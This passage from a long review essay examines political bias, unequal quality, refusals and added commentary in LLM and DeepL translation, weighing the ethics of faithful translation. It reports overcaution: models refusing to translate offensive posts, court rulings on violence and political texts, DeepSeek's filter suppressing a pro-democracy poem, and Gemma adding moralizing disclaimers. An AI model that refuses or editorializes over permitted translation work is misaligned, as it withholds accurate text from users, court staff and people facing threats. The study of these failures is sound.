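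In the sentences about US parties, both versions call the party only *sie* ("they") and differ in the goal, which is either *sozialen Umbruch* (social upheaval) or *soziale Stabilität* (social stability). DeepL might therefore have chosen its verbs to suit "change" and "stability", whichever party the article was about. Testing this would require pairing each party with both goals. Verbs that changed with the party would suggest a political association, while verbs that changed with the goal would suggest an ordinary habit of English phrasing.

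A noun in the same example may be better evidence for Sharkey's conclusion than the verbs, though he does not discuss it. *Umbruch* means a radical break, and "social change" is much milder, so the translation makes the Democrats sound more moderate than the German does. Sharkey's view would be supported if DeepL used "upheaval" for an *Umbruch* that conservatives wanted. But "social change" is also a stock phrase in English, so DeepL may have replaced an unusual expression with a common one, as ChatGPT-4 may have done with place names.

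An edit with no obvious political meaning can change how a system translates words elsewhere in the text. When Sharkey changed a character's name from Monika to Max in another story, DeepL replaced every "father" and "mother" with "dad" and "mum". He guessed that gender was not the reason. A study of political keywords would therefore need a baseline for such incidental changes, like the one that *Lost in Translation* obtained by rewording its test items. Researchers could swap names and other irrelevant words in hundreds of sentences, count how often the verbs change, and see whether swapping the parties changes them more often.

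Two examples would be weak evidence even if both readings were correct. If each pair were equally likely to sound better for the left or the right, both would favour the left one time in four. Sharkey also chose the examples from longer articles and does not report how many other sentences showed no difference or favoured the right. His experiments show that DeepL's wording depends on context in ways a user wouldn't expect, but they don't establish a bias towards the left.

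### Looking for bias with word lists

Automatic detection can cover far more sentences, but it makes many mistakes. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* introduces Translation Tangles, a framework that covers 12 language pairs in both directions. Its bias detection uses only translations into English and works in three stages.

First, a program compares each machine translation with a human reference. It flags the translation if the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.75 and either a word from a set of fixed lists appears in only one of them, or the translation names a person, place or group that the reference doesn't. Then an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks the translation against the reference and confirms or rejects the flag. Finally, people review a sample of 1,439 pairs. Two annotators judge each pair independently, and a third settles their disagreements.

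The people rejected most of the automatic flags:

| Method | Translations flagged | Flags that people confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists and similarity | 1,145 | 313 | 27% |
| LLM judge | 851 | 299 | 35% |

The true share for the first method is probably lower still, because the annotators reviewed most of the flags that the LLM had accepted but fewer than a third of those it had rejected. The program had raised 1,902 flags, and the LLM accepted 928 of them. The annotators confirmed only 14 of the 294 rejected flags they saw. If the samples were representative, they would have confirmed about a fifth of all the flags. The annotators found no bias that the program had missed, but they reviewed only 294 unflagged translations.

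Many of the false alarms come from the word lists. The list for cultural bias includes "rice", "tea" and "new year", and the one for racial bias includes "white", "black" and "brown". A translator who writes "a cup of tea" where the reference has "a hot drink" has used a word from the cultural list. The LLM judge also made some odd decisions. When the reference had an Estonian speaker wanting "to win at everything" and the translation said "be successful in everything", the judge called the difference a sociocultural bias, but the human annotators disagreed.

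The human annotators, the word list and the LLM judge all marked one of Llama 3.1's translations from Russian as religiously biased. The sentence describes a building on a riverbank that will serve as a landmark for fishermen. The reference translation calls it a church, while Llama called it a temple. The paper does not print the Russian sentence, but the word is most likely *khram*, which can mean either an Orthodox church or a temple of another religion. Llama probably picked the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, much as Google Translate did with "mortar".

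The mistake still matters because readers may imagine a building of a different faith. But to call it a bias, researchers would have to show that the model makes errors more often in one direction. They could collect sentences where the context makes *khram* clearly Christian and others where it is clearly Buddhist or Hindu. If the model often wrote "temple" for churches but rarely wrote "church" for temples, that would show a bias. If it made both errors about equally often, it would just be bad at using context. The similarity score for this sentence was 0.747, so a slightly closer paraphrase elsewhere in the sentence would have raised it above the threshold, and the program would not have flagged "temple".

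Comparing a machine translation with a human reference translation instead of the source can also make the human translator's change look like the machine's. In one sentence translated from Kazakh, the reference has "Christ's message of fraternity" and the machine translation has "the teachings of Jesus about brotherhood". An annotator wrote that replacing "Christ" with "Jesus" plays down the religious meaning. The two English versions do differ in this way, but if the Kazakh text says "Jesus", the human translator strengthened the religious meaning and the machine kept it unchanged.

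The researchers also counted more flags for smaller models and for languages with less training text. Translations from Gujarati had 220 flags, compared with 46 for German. But the program can only flag translations that differ a good deal from the reference, and a model that translates badly produces more of these. The difference may therefore largely reflect poor translation quality.

None of the framework's six categories of bias is political, and its word lists contain neither "terrorist" nor "occupation", so it would miss most of the replacements that Levit and colleagues studied. Adding political words to the lists would help little unless the researchers also dropped the similarity threshold, which would leave them even more false alarms to check by hand.

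### Deciding who "the aggressor" is

Some contested terms accuse a party without naming it. An Arabic report may say that "the occupation" closed a road, and a Ukrainian one that "the aggressor" shelled a town. A translator who writes "Israel" or "Russia" instead makes the report clearer but removes the accusation. The translator also has to work out who is meant, and may get it wrong.

In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested how newer models interpret such words. They asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3, to translate recipes into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. They wrote the requests in English and 16 other languages. Each recipe was for either a national dish, such as borscht for Ukraine, or plain pancakes. They repeated every combination ten times and collected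 15,680 responses.

The models often guessed a language rather than asking which one the user wanted. All eight linked requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani with Russian, and requests in Hebrew with Arabic. These links could reflect political judgments or simply geography, since all eight also linked Portuguese with Spanish and Thai with Lao. Apart from English, Russian was the most common target language for almost every model and every label, including the supposedly neutral "neighbour", so some models may have guessed Russian because it is a large language nearby.

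The differences between labels are better evidence that the wording mattered. When the label was "aggressor", Mistral Large translated some Spanish and Portuguese requests into Russian, even though the dishes in those requests came from Costa Rica and Brazil, which Russia has never ruled and does not border. When the label was "coloniser", it almost never switched languages. Gorovaia and colleagues present these as descriptive patterns and ran no significance tests. They also set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so repeating each request ten times produced many responses but little additional independent evidence.

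The experiment doesn't show that a model would replace "the aggressor" when translating a full text. In that case, the model would be given the target language and could translate the word literally, without identifying whom it refers to. A closer test would put the same words into news reports, count how often the translation replaces them with a country's name, and compare the rates between countries.

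GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification more often than the other models. That is sensible in a chat, where the user can reply. A service that translates posts automatically has nobody to ask, so it has to either keep the accusation vague or name the accused itself.

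## Are some political parties translated worse than others?

LLMs translate some parties' speeches slightly worse than others', at least according to automatic scores. In the European Parliament, speeches by the radical left and by members without a political group score lowest, and those by the big mainstream groups score highest. This gap doesn't show that the translations changed what anyone said.

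Unequal translation quality can be unfair even if the errors have no political direction. If a system garbles one sentence in ten for a small party and one in twenty for a large one, foreign readers will think the small party's speakers are less articulate, though a stance test might detect no political shift. Lerner and Yvon apply to party membership the principle of group fairness, which holds that a system should work equally well for different groups and is usually applied to attributes such as gender. Equal quality would matter most where people debate through machine translation, as citizens did at the EU's Conference on the Future of Europe.

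### Ranking parties with a voting method

Lerner and Yvon took sentences from the Parliament's debates of 2009 to 2011. Each sentence is available in 21 languages and labelled with the speaker's party. They tested five openly released models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families on 23,386 sentences, all from 2011. Each model translated every sentence from each language into the other 20, for a total of 420 language pairs and about 9.8 million translations per model. The models received one sentence at a time, without the rest of the speech.

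Lerner and Yvon scored the translations by comparing them with the Parliament's own human translations, using COMET and sBLEU, a sentence-level form of BLEU given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores aren't comparable across language pairs. For example, Qwen3-8B averages 44 from Spanish into English but only 9 from Spanish into Estonian. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked the parties within each pair and combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives the lowest-scoring party in each pair 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to 7 for the best of the eight.

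This small example uses Qwen3-8B's sBLEU scores for two target languages, averaged over all source languages:

| Group | Into English | Points | Into German | Points | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-left (S&D) | 36.60 | 7 | 21.34 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 36.04 | 5 | 21.35 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 36.35 | 6 | 21.10 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 35.65 | 3 | 21.73 | 7 | 5.0 |
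| Eurosceptic right (EFD) | 36.00 | 4 | 21.00 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Greens (EFA) | 34.67 | 1 | 20.38 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Radical left (NGL) | 35.01 | 2 | 19.70 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Members without a group | 34.65 | 0 | 18.10 | 0 | 0.0 |

If party made no difference, each group would come high in some pairs and low in others, and would average 3.5 points. Over all 420 pairs, the averages were far from equal:

| Group | Qwen3-8B, sBLEU | Qwen3-8B, COMET | Llama-3.1-8B, sBLEU | Llama-3.1-8B, COMET |
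|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 1.18 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Greens | 3.55 | 1.47 | 3.63 | 1.13 |
| Centre-left | 5.22 | 5.82 | 5.11 | 5.61 |
| Liberals | 5.13 | 4.82 | 4.83 | 4.94 |
| Centre-right | 5.17 | 6.64 | 4.56 | 6.37 |
| Conservatives | 3.02 | 3.41 | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Eurosceptic right | 3.08 | 4.02 | 2.84 | 3.58 |
| Members without a group | 1.65 | 1.03 | 2.20 | 1.72 |

The scores don't rise or fall steadily from left to right. The radical left scores lowest, which a simple bias towards the left would not produce. The three highest-scoring groups were also the three largest in the Parliament, so size predicts the scores at least as well as ideology does. The Greens' position is less certain, because they score close to average on sBLEU but near the bottom on COMET.

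### About one point in a hundred

The Borda count hides the size of the gaps. In the example, the Greens led the members without a group by 0.02 in translations into English, and the radical left led them by 1.6 in translations into German, but each lead was worth one point.

The raw scores are much closer together than the rankings suggest. Averaged over the 21 target languages, Qwen3-8B's sBLEU scores range from 18.3 for the radical left and the members without a group to 19.4 for the centre-left and centre-right. The best- and worst-scoring groups are about two points apart in each of four models when translating into English. The gap is three to four points into German. sBLEU scores vary far more with the language of the original text than with the speaker's party. Qwen3-8B scores almost 16 points higher when translating into English from Spanish than from Lithuanian.

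The gap is consistent across language pairs. In the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, party made a statistically significant difference in 304 to 363 of the 420 pairs by sBLEU, and in at least 418 by COMET. But every pair uses the same sentences, so if the radical left's sentences in 2011 happened to be unusually hard to translate, its scores would be lower in every pair.

Many of the sentences also come from the same speakers. The two lowest-ranked groups were small, so a few frequent speakers with unusual styles could explain much of their result. Researchers could check this by leaving out one speaker at a time and recalculating the ranking.

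### What a lower score can mean

A low score can mean that a model softened a speech, garbled it, or stayed closer to the original than the Parliament's translator did. No human judged the translations, so it isn't clear which happened. Lerner and Yvon say that people should confirm the results on a smaller scale before anyone acts on them.

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) provide some evidence in *Demographics and Democracy* that translation can obscure a speaker's position. They had GPT-4o read 1,548 speeches from the European Parliament, split evenly between speakers who voted for and against the proposal under debate, and predict how each speaker voted. GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time when it read the speeches in their original languages and 78.1% when it read its own translations. It was right 76.4% of the time with Google's translations and 75.8% with those of an older model, T5.

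In nearly all the extra mistakes with translated speeches, GPT-4o mistook opponents for supporters. The published scores imply that it recognized just under 90% of supporters whether it read the original or a translation. It recognized about 79% of opponents in the original speeches, but only 62% to 68% in translation.

This looks like softening, but vaguer translations could also explain it. When GPT-4o got only the debate topic and the speaker's gender, it predicted "for" almost every time, so making speeches vaguer, but no friendlier to the proposal, would also push its guesses towards "for". Human readers could help to decide between the two explanations by rating how strongly each speech opposes the proposal, in the original and in translation. Splitting the ratings by party would show whether worse-translated groups also lose more of their message.

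### Topic, language and human translators

A party might score badly because its members talk about difficult subjects. To test this, Lerner and Yvon used each speaker's parliamentary committee as a stand-in for the topic and ran an analysis of variance, which estimates the effects of several factors at once. With Qwen3-8B, party still made a significant difference in 318 of the 420 pairs by sBLEU and 419 by COMET. Results were similar with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, at 288 and 411 pairs.

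However, a speaker's committee is a poor guide to a sentence's topic. The sample sentence in their paper, "In Europe, we have freedom of the press", is coded under the transport committee because its speaker was a member. Differences in topic could therefore still explain part of the apparent effect of party.

The groups' members also come from different countries, so they speak different languages. When Lerner and Yvon controlled for the original language of each speech, party remained significant by sBLEU in 238 pairs for Qwen3-8B, but in only 179, less than half of all pairs, for the smaller Qwen3-4B. By COMET, it remained significant in almost all pairs. In 412 pairs, the gap between parties in Qwen3-8B's sBLEU scores also varied with the language the members had spoken (an interaction), which a single ranking for the whole Parliament does not show.

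Differences in the human translations are probably the hardest explanation to rule out. For any one speech, only 20 of the 420 pairs start from the speaker's own words, and another 20 use those words as the reference. In the other 380, both the source and the reference are translations. For a German speech, for example, the Finnish-to-Polish test uses a Finnish translation and a Polish one, and the Parliament's translators may have made both from an English version. If they translated the radical left more freely than other groups, the Finnish and Polish texts would differ more. Even a perfect translation of the Finnish would then score lower against the Polish.

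Lerner and Yvon dealt with part of this by leaving out the cases where a model translates into the language of the original speech, and the results did not change. They had also kept only sentences whose English version had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with each of the other versions. This removes the freest translations, but it may also remove many idioms, slogans and inventive insults. The remaining sentences are probably easier to translate than the ones that readers of this kind of politics care about most. Having bilingual judges compare each machine translation directly with the original speech would avoid the reference problem altogether.

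The models may also have seen the debates during training, since EuroParl, the best-known collection of them, is a standard resource for machine translation. In *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, Lerner and Yvon left out two European models, EuroLLM and Salamandra, because both were trained on EuroParl. Only 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations matched the reference exactly, so it had not memorized the debates on any large scale. But a model can become familiar with a group's phrases without memorizing whole sentences. Larger groups get more speaking time in the Parliament, so any debates in the training data would have made the model most familiar with their language.

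### Are some parties harder to predict?

If models have seen less text like a small party's, they should find its language harder to predict. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested this idea with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text t of L tokens,

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(t))

where P(t) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, P(t) is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time.

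The study covered the five models from the translation study and their pretrained versions, ten in total. Unlike a translation score, perplexity needs no reference translation, so Lerner and Yvon could also use party programmes and debates from national parliaments. Together, the texts covered 37 languages.

For the European Parliament speeches, the pretrained Qwen3-8B gave these results, next to the post-trained model's ranking for translation:

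| Group | Perplexity | Rank for predictability | Rank for translation (sBLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-right | 14.2 | Joint 1st | 2nd |
| Centre-left | 14.2 | Joint 1st | 1st |
| Eurosceptic right | 14.6 | 3rd | 5th |
| Liberals | 15.9 | 4th | 3rd |
| Radical left | 16.0 | 5th | 8th |
| Greens | 16.6 | 6th | 4th |
| Conservatives | 16.9 | 7th | 6th |
| Members without a group | 17.2 | 8th | 7th |

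Differences in predictability are consistent with the translation results for the two biggest groups and for the members without a group. They fit poorly for the radical left, whose speeches were translated worst but were only slightly harder to predict than the liberals'. With the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, the radical left's speeches were easier to predict than the liberals', yet they were again translated worst.

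Across the five pretrained models, the correlation between a party's perplexity and its Borda count ranged from −0.26 to −0.74 with sBLEU and from −0.43 to −0.88 with COMET. A negative correlation means that parties with less predictable text were translated worse, as expected. But with only eight groups, a correlation must be about 0.74 or larger in size to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only three of the ten correlations are that large, all from Qwen models.

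The correlations are stronger, from −0.57 to −0.95, when the model is given the source text before it predicts the human translation. But these correlations are less informative, because a model that gives the human translation a low probability is unlikely to produce it, and so tends to score badly against it. They confirm that the two measures are related but don't explain why the probability is low.

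The vote predictions by Yang and colleagues also suggest that models have some difficulty with the left of the Parliament even when no translation is involved. Working from the original speeches, GPT-4o predicted about 88% of votes correctly for the liberals and the centre-left, but only 75% for the radical left and 66% for the Greens. Its accuracy was not low for all parties outside the mainstream, since it reached 86% for the far right. The samples for the radical left and the Greens were small, at about 140 speeches each.

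Party programmes produced a different order. Lerner and Yvon compared five families of parties in ten languages, using Borda counts from 0 (hardest to predict) to 4 (easiest), with an expected average of 2. For the pretrained Llama-3.1-70B, social democrats scored 3.3, conservatives 2.4, other left-wing parties 2.1, liberals 1.8, and nationalists and the radical right 0.4. Lerner and Yvon expect models to translate nationalist programmes worse as well, but their results for the radical left show that perplexity can be a poor guide to translation quality.

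High perplexity may reflect how new a party is rather than its ideology. In Portuguese programmes, the same model needed an average of 141 bits to encode a text by the far-right party Chega, compared with 113 to 127 for the other eight parties. Chega was founded in 2019, so the model had probably seen much less text by or about it than by or about older parties. Comparing new centrist parties with old nationalist ones would help to separate the effects of ideology and newness.

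Lerner and Yvon also found that post-training hardly changed which parties' speeches were hard to predict. The perplexities of the pretrained and post-trained versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. They conclude that the unfairness comes from pretraining, which is plausible for predictability but less certain for translation, because only the post-trained models translated the speeches. Researchers could test this by having both versions translate the same speeches and comparing the gaps in translation quality between parties.

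## When do models refuse or add commentary, and should they?

When someone only asks for a translation, current models usually provide one without comment. The known exceptions are mostly texts about sex and violence. The claim that models also lecture readers about politics rests largely on reports from 2023 that contain few numbers. Whether a model should ever refuse or add commentary is an ethical question, and human translators disagree about it in their own work.

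### What models do with a plain request

Much of the commentary that models add to translations passes no moral judgment on the text. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the output of eight general-purpose models in the field's annual competition in 2024. GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost always returned only a translation. When the other models added something, 83% of the time they offered several translations for different contexts, mainly because the source text was too short to settle the meaning. Otherwise, they gave one translation and explained their choice of words.

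Refusals were more common than commentary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly refused texts it treated as harmful or copyrighted, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large refused input that was hardly language, such as web addresses and emojis. Of all the refusals, 68% involved social media posts and 3% involved news. These shares depend partly on how many posts and news stories the test contained, but they aren't evidence that 2024 models routinely refused to translate news.

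Smaller models can be more likely to refuse to translate insults. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some posts it considered offensive or hateful. Adding translation guidelines raised refusals to as much as 8% in two collections of posts, probably because the guidelines told the model to preserve profanity. Skórski gave Claude a similar instruction to keep the tone of moral posts, and it mostly worked, but a weaker model may refuse to translate when given the same instruction.

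### Court rulings on violent crime

The best test of plain translation requests uses rulings from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use LLMs to draft translations between the country's official languages. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 most disturbing passages from a pool of 648. Most described sexual offences, many against children, and the rest described physical violence.

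The researchers prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English, and asked five openly released models to translate every version into the other three languages. This made 2,400 different requests, which each model received three times. Three LLM judges then voted on whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained a disclaimer about the content.

Alibaba's Qwen3 32B never refused and never added a disclaimer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 7.0% of the requests but added no disclaimers. The other three models added them often, especially in English:

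| Model | Refused | Disclaimer, into German | Into French | Into Italian | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

Gemma almost never refused to translate, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, which a count of refusals alone would miss. Some of these additions moralize. When asked to summarize one ruling in English, Gemma began, "This passage describes a horrific act of sexual abuse." Wuhrmann and colleagues warn that court staff may see such remarks as attempts to influence how they judge a case.

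The same example also shows how a model can avoid refusals and disclaimers but still present an accusation as fact. The German passage uses the verb form *habe*, which marks reported speech and lets a court recount an accusation without endorsing it. Gemma's opening treats the abuse as fact. Qwen's summary, which the researchers count as clean, also begins by stating as fact that the man "was alone with" his daughter. The paper prints only the first words of each summary, so a later "allegedly" may have restored the distinction. The researchers also tried to measure whether models sanitized the rulings, but dropped the measure because the LLM judges scored it inconsistently.

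Refusals followed a different pattern from disclaimers. Llama refused most often when translating into French (13.6%) and least often into German (1.9%), while GPT-OSS refused least often into English (4.4%). Writing the instruction in the language of the ruling rather than the target language multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. This result is especially convincing because the ruling stayed the same.

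The rates would be far lower in ordinary court work, since the researchers chose the worst passages. The test also contains no political texts. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine LLMs to rewrite hate speech in harmless language. The models were more likely to refuse when the speech attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. A model that refuses to tone down a political insult might also refuse to translate one, but this study can't confirm that, because the models were asked to change the text rather than translate it.

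### News stories and "values"

The boldest claims about moralizing come from the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide. In *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, a blog post from about September 2023, the project's Kalev Leetaru wrote that LLMs routinely refused to translate mainstream news articles because they conflicted with the values of the company that made the model. Leetaru also described models that rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government, and models that added commentary to the text.

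In his illustration, a Russian official says that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. The translation adds a sentence calling this a false justification for an unprovoked invasion. Readers would take the added sentence for part of the official's statement, and an analyst searching the translations could conclude that the Kremlin had admitted to lying.

The next day, GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* claimed that models blocked coverage of Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues and discrimination far more often than other news. If so, rules meant to protect these groups would keep foreign readers from seeing their complaints. But neither post names a model or gives any counts, and Leetaru introduces the sentence about Nazis as something a model "might" produce.

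GDELT Project's *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, from about the same time, does give numbers, though its test doesn't involve values. Google's PaLM had eleven attempts at a Chinese news passage about a girl who cut off a customer's hair in a beauty salon. It returned "blocked" six times, while the post shows ChatGPT translating the passage every time. The technical record of a blocked attempt lists 241 tokens of output but no text, so PaLM had probably written a translation that a separate safety filter then suppressed by mistake.

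The successful translations are a small example of how tone can vary. People quoted in the story call the girl a *xiong haizi*, slang for a badly behaved child. One of PaLM's versions uses "brat", while all five of ChatGPT's use the milder "mischievous" or "misbehaving".

GDELT now relies on an LLM for translation. *Great News From GDELT Project* (Price, 2026) relays GDELT's announcement that Google's Gemini had translated more than 2.4 million foreign television broadcasts. *A Major Breakthrough In Translation Scalability* (GDELT Project), which covers the first million, reports that Gemini leaves out no text when the prompt is right. About one attempt in ten failed, which the post attributes to the time codes in the transcripts. The archive covers 25 years of news, including a great deal about war, religion and discrimination. If Gemini had refused these subjects as often as the 2023 posts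 describe, the gaps would have been easy to notice.

A translation with no gaps can still change the meaning of a text. GDELT Project's *Translating Television News From Across The World*, an earlier test, compared how three versions of Gemini 2.5 translated a Chinese report about a US attack on Houthi boats. The fastest version invented a name for a ship and wrote "militants" where the other two wrote "armed personnel", the literal meaning of the Chinese. GDELT later used the fastest version for the archive.

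### Asking for a slanted translation

Sharkey asked models to translate texts in line with a named ideology, for example to make "a feminist translation" of a German short story, so his refusal rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary translation requests. GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 of these ideological requests in late 2023. GPT-4o refused 2 of 41 in 2025, and accepted communist and anti-environmentalist requests that GPT-4 had rejected.

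In this test, refusing can protect the source text. GPT-4 declined to produce a far-right translation, responding that its function was to provide "accurate, neutral, and unbiased translations". A model that complies changes the text's politics as the user asked. The drop from 42% to 5% therefore shows that GPT-4o complied more often with requests to distort a text. It doesn't show how often either model would refuse to translate a far-right text, or add commentary, when the user wanted a faithful translation.

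GPT-4o did add disclaimers to some of these translations. It described a fascist version as a "stylistic interpretation" rather than an endorsement, and added similar disavowals to far-right and anti-feminist versions. These comments are about the slant the user requested, not the content of the source text. They are still politically selective, since GPT-4o produced other slants without comment.

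DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused a different set of requests, those for anti-Communist Party, pro-NATO, progressive and syndicalist translations. Sharkey links these refusals to the party's interests, reasoning that progressives want to change the existing order and syndicalists want to give power to trade unions. His explanation is persuasive for the anti-party and pro-NATO requests, but the reasoning he applies to the other two could explain the refusal of almost any ideology.

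### A poem and two articles about Ukraine

In April 2025, Sharkey also gave DeepSeek some plain requests, including one to translate "Daylight" into English. The poem, by the Taiwanese writer Tseng Kuei-hai, ends with a call to embrace democracy and freedom and never let go. DeepSeek translated the whole poem competently, but seconds later a message replaced the translation, saying that the request was beyond DeepSeek's current scope.

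The model could evidently translate the poem, so the refusal must have come from a later check on the output, much as with PaLM. Here, though, the reason was probably political, because the poem celebrates a democratic Taiwan and China's rules for AI prohibit content that might "subvert state power" or "damage the national image".

Next, Sharkey asked DeepSeek to translate two articles about the war in Ukraine into Chinese. It translated one by the American economist Jeffrey Sachs, which blamed the war on NATO expansion. It refused to translate a comparable article that took a hard line against Russia and supported NATO. This is what a political filter would do, but one pair of articles can't establish a pattern. DeepSeek may have refused the second article because of a forbidden name or phrase that had little to do with its argument.

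Chance may also have played a part. In the Swiss study, identical requests did not always get the same response, and Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation to randomness. To check, Sharkey would need to submit several matched pairs of articles many times each. He could also swap the positions in one article, so that both versions contained the same names.

If such refusals are systematic, they can slant what readers see even when every completed translation is accurate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 articles are hostile to a government, and a system refuses 50 of the hostile ones and translates the other 950 articles perfectly. Readers get 350 hostile articles out of 950, so the hostile share falls from 40% to 37%. McNemar's test would show no shift, because every translated article keeps its stance. This illustrates Baker and Chesterman's point that the choice of texts matters as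 much as the wording. To see the effect, researchers have to count refused texts as a separate outcome.

### Recipes in the enemy's language

Gorovaia and colleagues also recorded refusals and comments in their recipe experiment, in which models had to guess which language belonged to the "enemy" or "aggressor". Outright refusals were rare, even from DeepSeek and Claude, which had the highest rates.

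The models differed more in how readily they guessed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked only 11 pairs of languages and GPT-5 linked 25, while the four Chinese models linked between 35 and 42. None of the models defaulted to its developer's language.

Some models explained their guesses, most often Kimi K3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek and GLM-5, and they usually referred to a war, an occupation or colonial rule. Someone who wanted a pancake recipe could therefore get a remark about which country had invaded another. These remarks are political commentary, but the request made them hard to avoid, because a model can't choose the aggressor's language without deciding who the aggressor is.

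### The case for translating what is there

In *Proposal for a Hieronymic Oath* (2001), Andrew Chesterman proposed that translators take an oath, much as doctors do. The oath is named after St Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, and includes a promise not to represent source texts unfairly. A translator who keeps that promise will make a repugnant speech as repugnant in translation as it was in the original.

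Translations should be faithful mainly because readers need to know what was said. A voter abroad who reads a cleaned-up version of a politician's attack on migrants will underestimate the politician. The migrants need an accurate version even more, because they may have to answer the attack or report it to the police. Unmarked additions are also unfair to the author, since readers will attribute them to him.

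Historians need faithful translations for similar reasons. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler had Gemini translate the 18th-century memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman whom Austria held as a prisoner of war for 11 years. Some passages describe warfare and violence. If a safety filter blocks one, it protects nobody, and the historian loses part of the evidence.

Accountability is another reason for models to translate faithfully. It is the first topic in *Ethics in the Translation and Interpreting Curriculum* (Baker, 2013), a report on how universities teach translators about ethics. A human translator who tones down a speech can be asked why, and may lose the client. A reader who gets a toned-down speech from a model usually doesn't know to ask. The change may also result from a rule that a few people at one company made for every text the model translates.

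### The case for stepping in

Mona Baker's *Translation and Conflict*, which Sharkey quotes, holds that translators face a "basic ethical choice" with every assignment. They can reproduce the ideologies in a text or dissociate themselves from those ideologies, if necessary by refusing the assignment. On this view, a translator who translates propaganda without comment helps spread it and shares some responsibility for its effects.

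Maria Tymoczko argues that translators never occupy a neutral space, which makes the choice harder to avoid. In *Ethics and machine translation*, Moorkens (2022) takes a similar view of machines, which he says reflect their developers' values. If so, a developer who claims only to let a model translate has already made political choices, such as what data to train it on and which tone to reward.

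Tymoczko's argument shows that perfect neutrality is impossible, but not that all departures from the source are equally acceptable. Someone translating *Regime* has to choose between "regime" and "government", and either choice may have a political effect, but no translator has to add that violence is wrong. A developer can accept the argument and still train a model to avoid changes that the language doesn't require.

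Baker's argument for refusal is also harder to apply to a machine. A translator who turns down a job acts on her own convictions and gives up the fee, and the client can hire someone else. When a model used by millions of people refuses, the users bear the loss, and some of them can't afford another translator.

The best argument for intervention is that a translation can help someone harm a particular person. If a man wants a death threat translated into his neighbour's language so that he can send it to her, a human translator would be right to refuse. But the neighbour might paste in the same threat after receiving it, to find out what it says. Refusing her would be dangerous, and softening the threat would be worse, because she might then not call the police. The text is the same in both cases, and the request may not show which of them is asking.

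*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) says that the right ethical response depends on the text and the situation. It also suggests that machine translation may need ethical rules separate from those for AI in general. As the death threat example shows, a rule against producing threats makes sense when a model writes messages, but applying it to translation would fail the people who most need to understand a threat.

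Translators who want to comment without changing the text can use a footnote or a preface. A footnote to the Russian statement could explain that its claim about Nazis is false, and readers would still know what the official said. But someone has to decide which claims get a footnote, and a model that corrected Russian officials but never American ones would be biased even if every correction were accurate.

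### What models do by default

The conflicting principles in ETHICA-MT, the test by Asscher and colleagues, come from translation studies. Such principles can clash when, for example, an asylum seeker loses his temper in an interview and insults the official who will decide his case. An interpreter committed to faithful representation would translate the insult. One who puts the asylum seeker's interests first might say only that he is upset. One who mainly wants to keep the conversation going might ask him whether he really wants the insult translated.

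Current models tend to default to faithful representation, which is good evidence that they don't try to improve the morals of what they translate. It is weaker evidence that their translations are accurate. The flattening of politeness that Havaldar and colleagues found can happen without any ethical aim, and a model that favours faithfulness in a dilemma could still make furious comments sound merely annoyed.

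The public may also hold machines to a different standard. In *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, Asscher and Glikson had 284 people judge a translation made for an immigrant worker in an encounter with someone more powerful. All participants judged the same text, but some believed a person had translated it and others believed a machine had. Translators and non-translators alike rated the text as less accurate, less likely to help the worker, and worse at conveying his cultural and emotional otherness if they believed it was a machine translation.

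The experiment compared attitudes towards the translator but did not vary how far the translation departed from the source, so it can't show whether people would welcome a machine that softened the worker's words or added a note in his favour. A follow-up could give participants faithful, softened and annotated versions, each attributed to a person or a machine. Some participants would also have to see the original meaning, since people can hardly object to a change they don't know about.

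### Developers' rules

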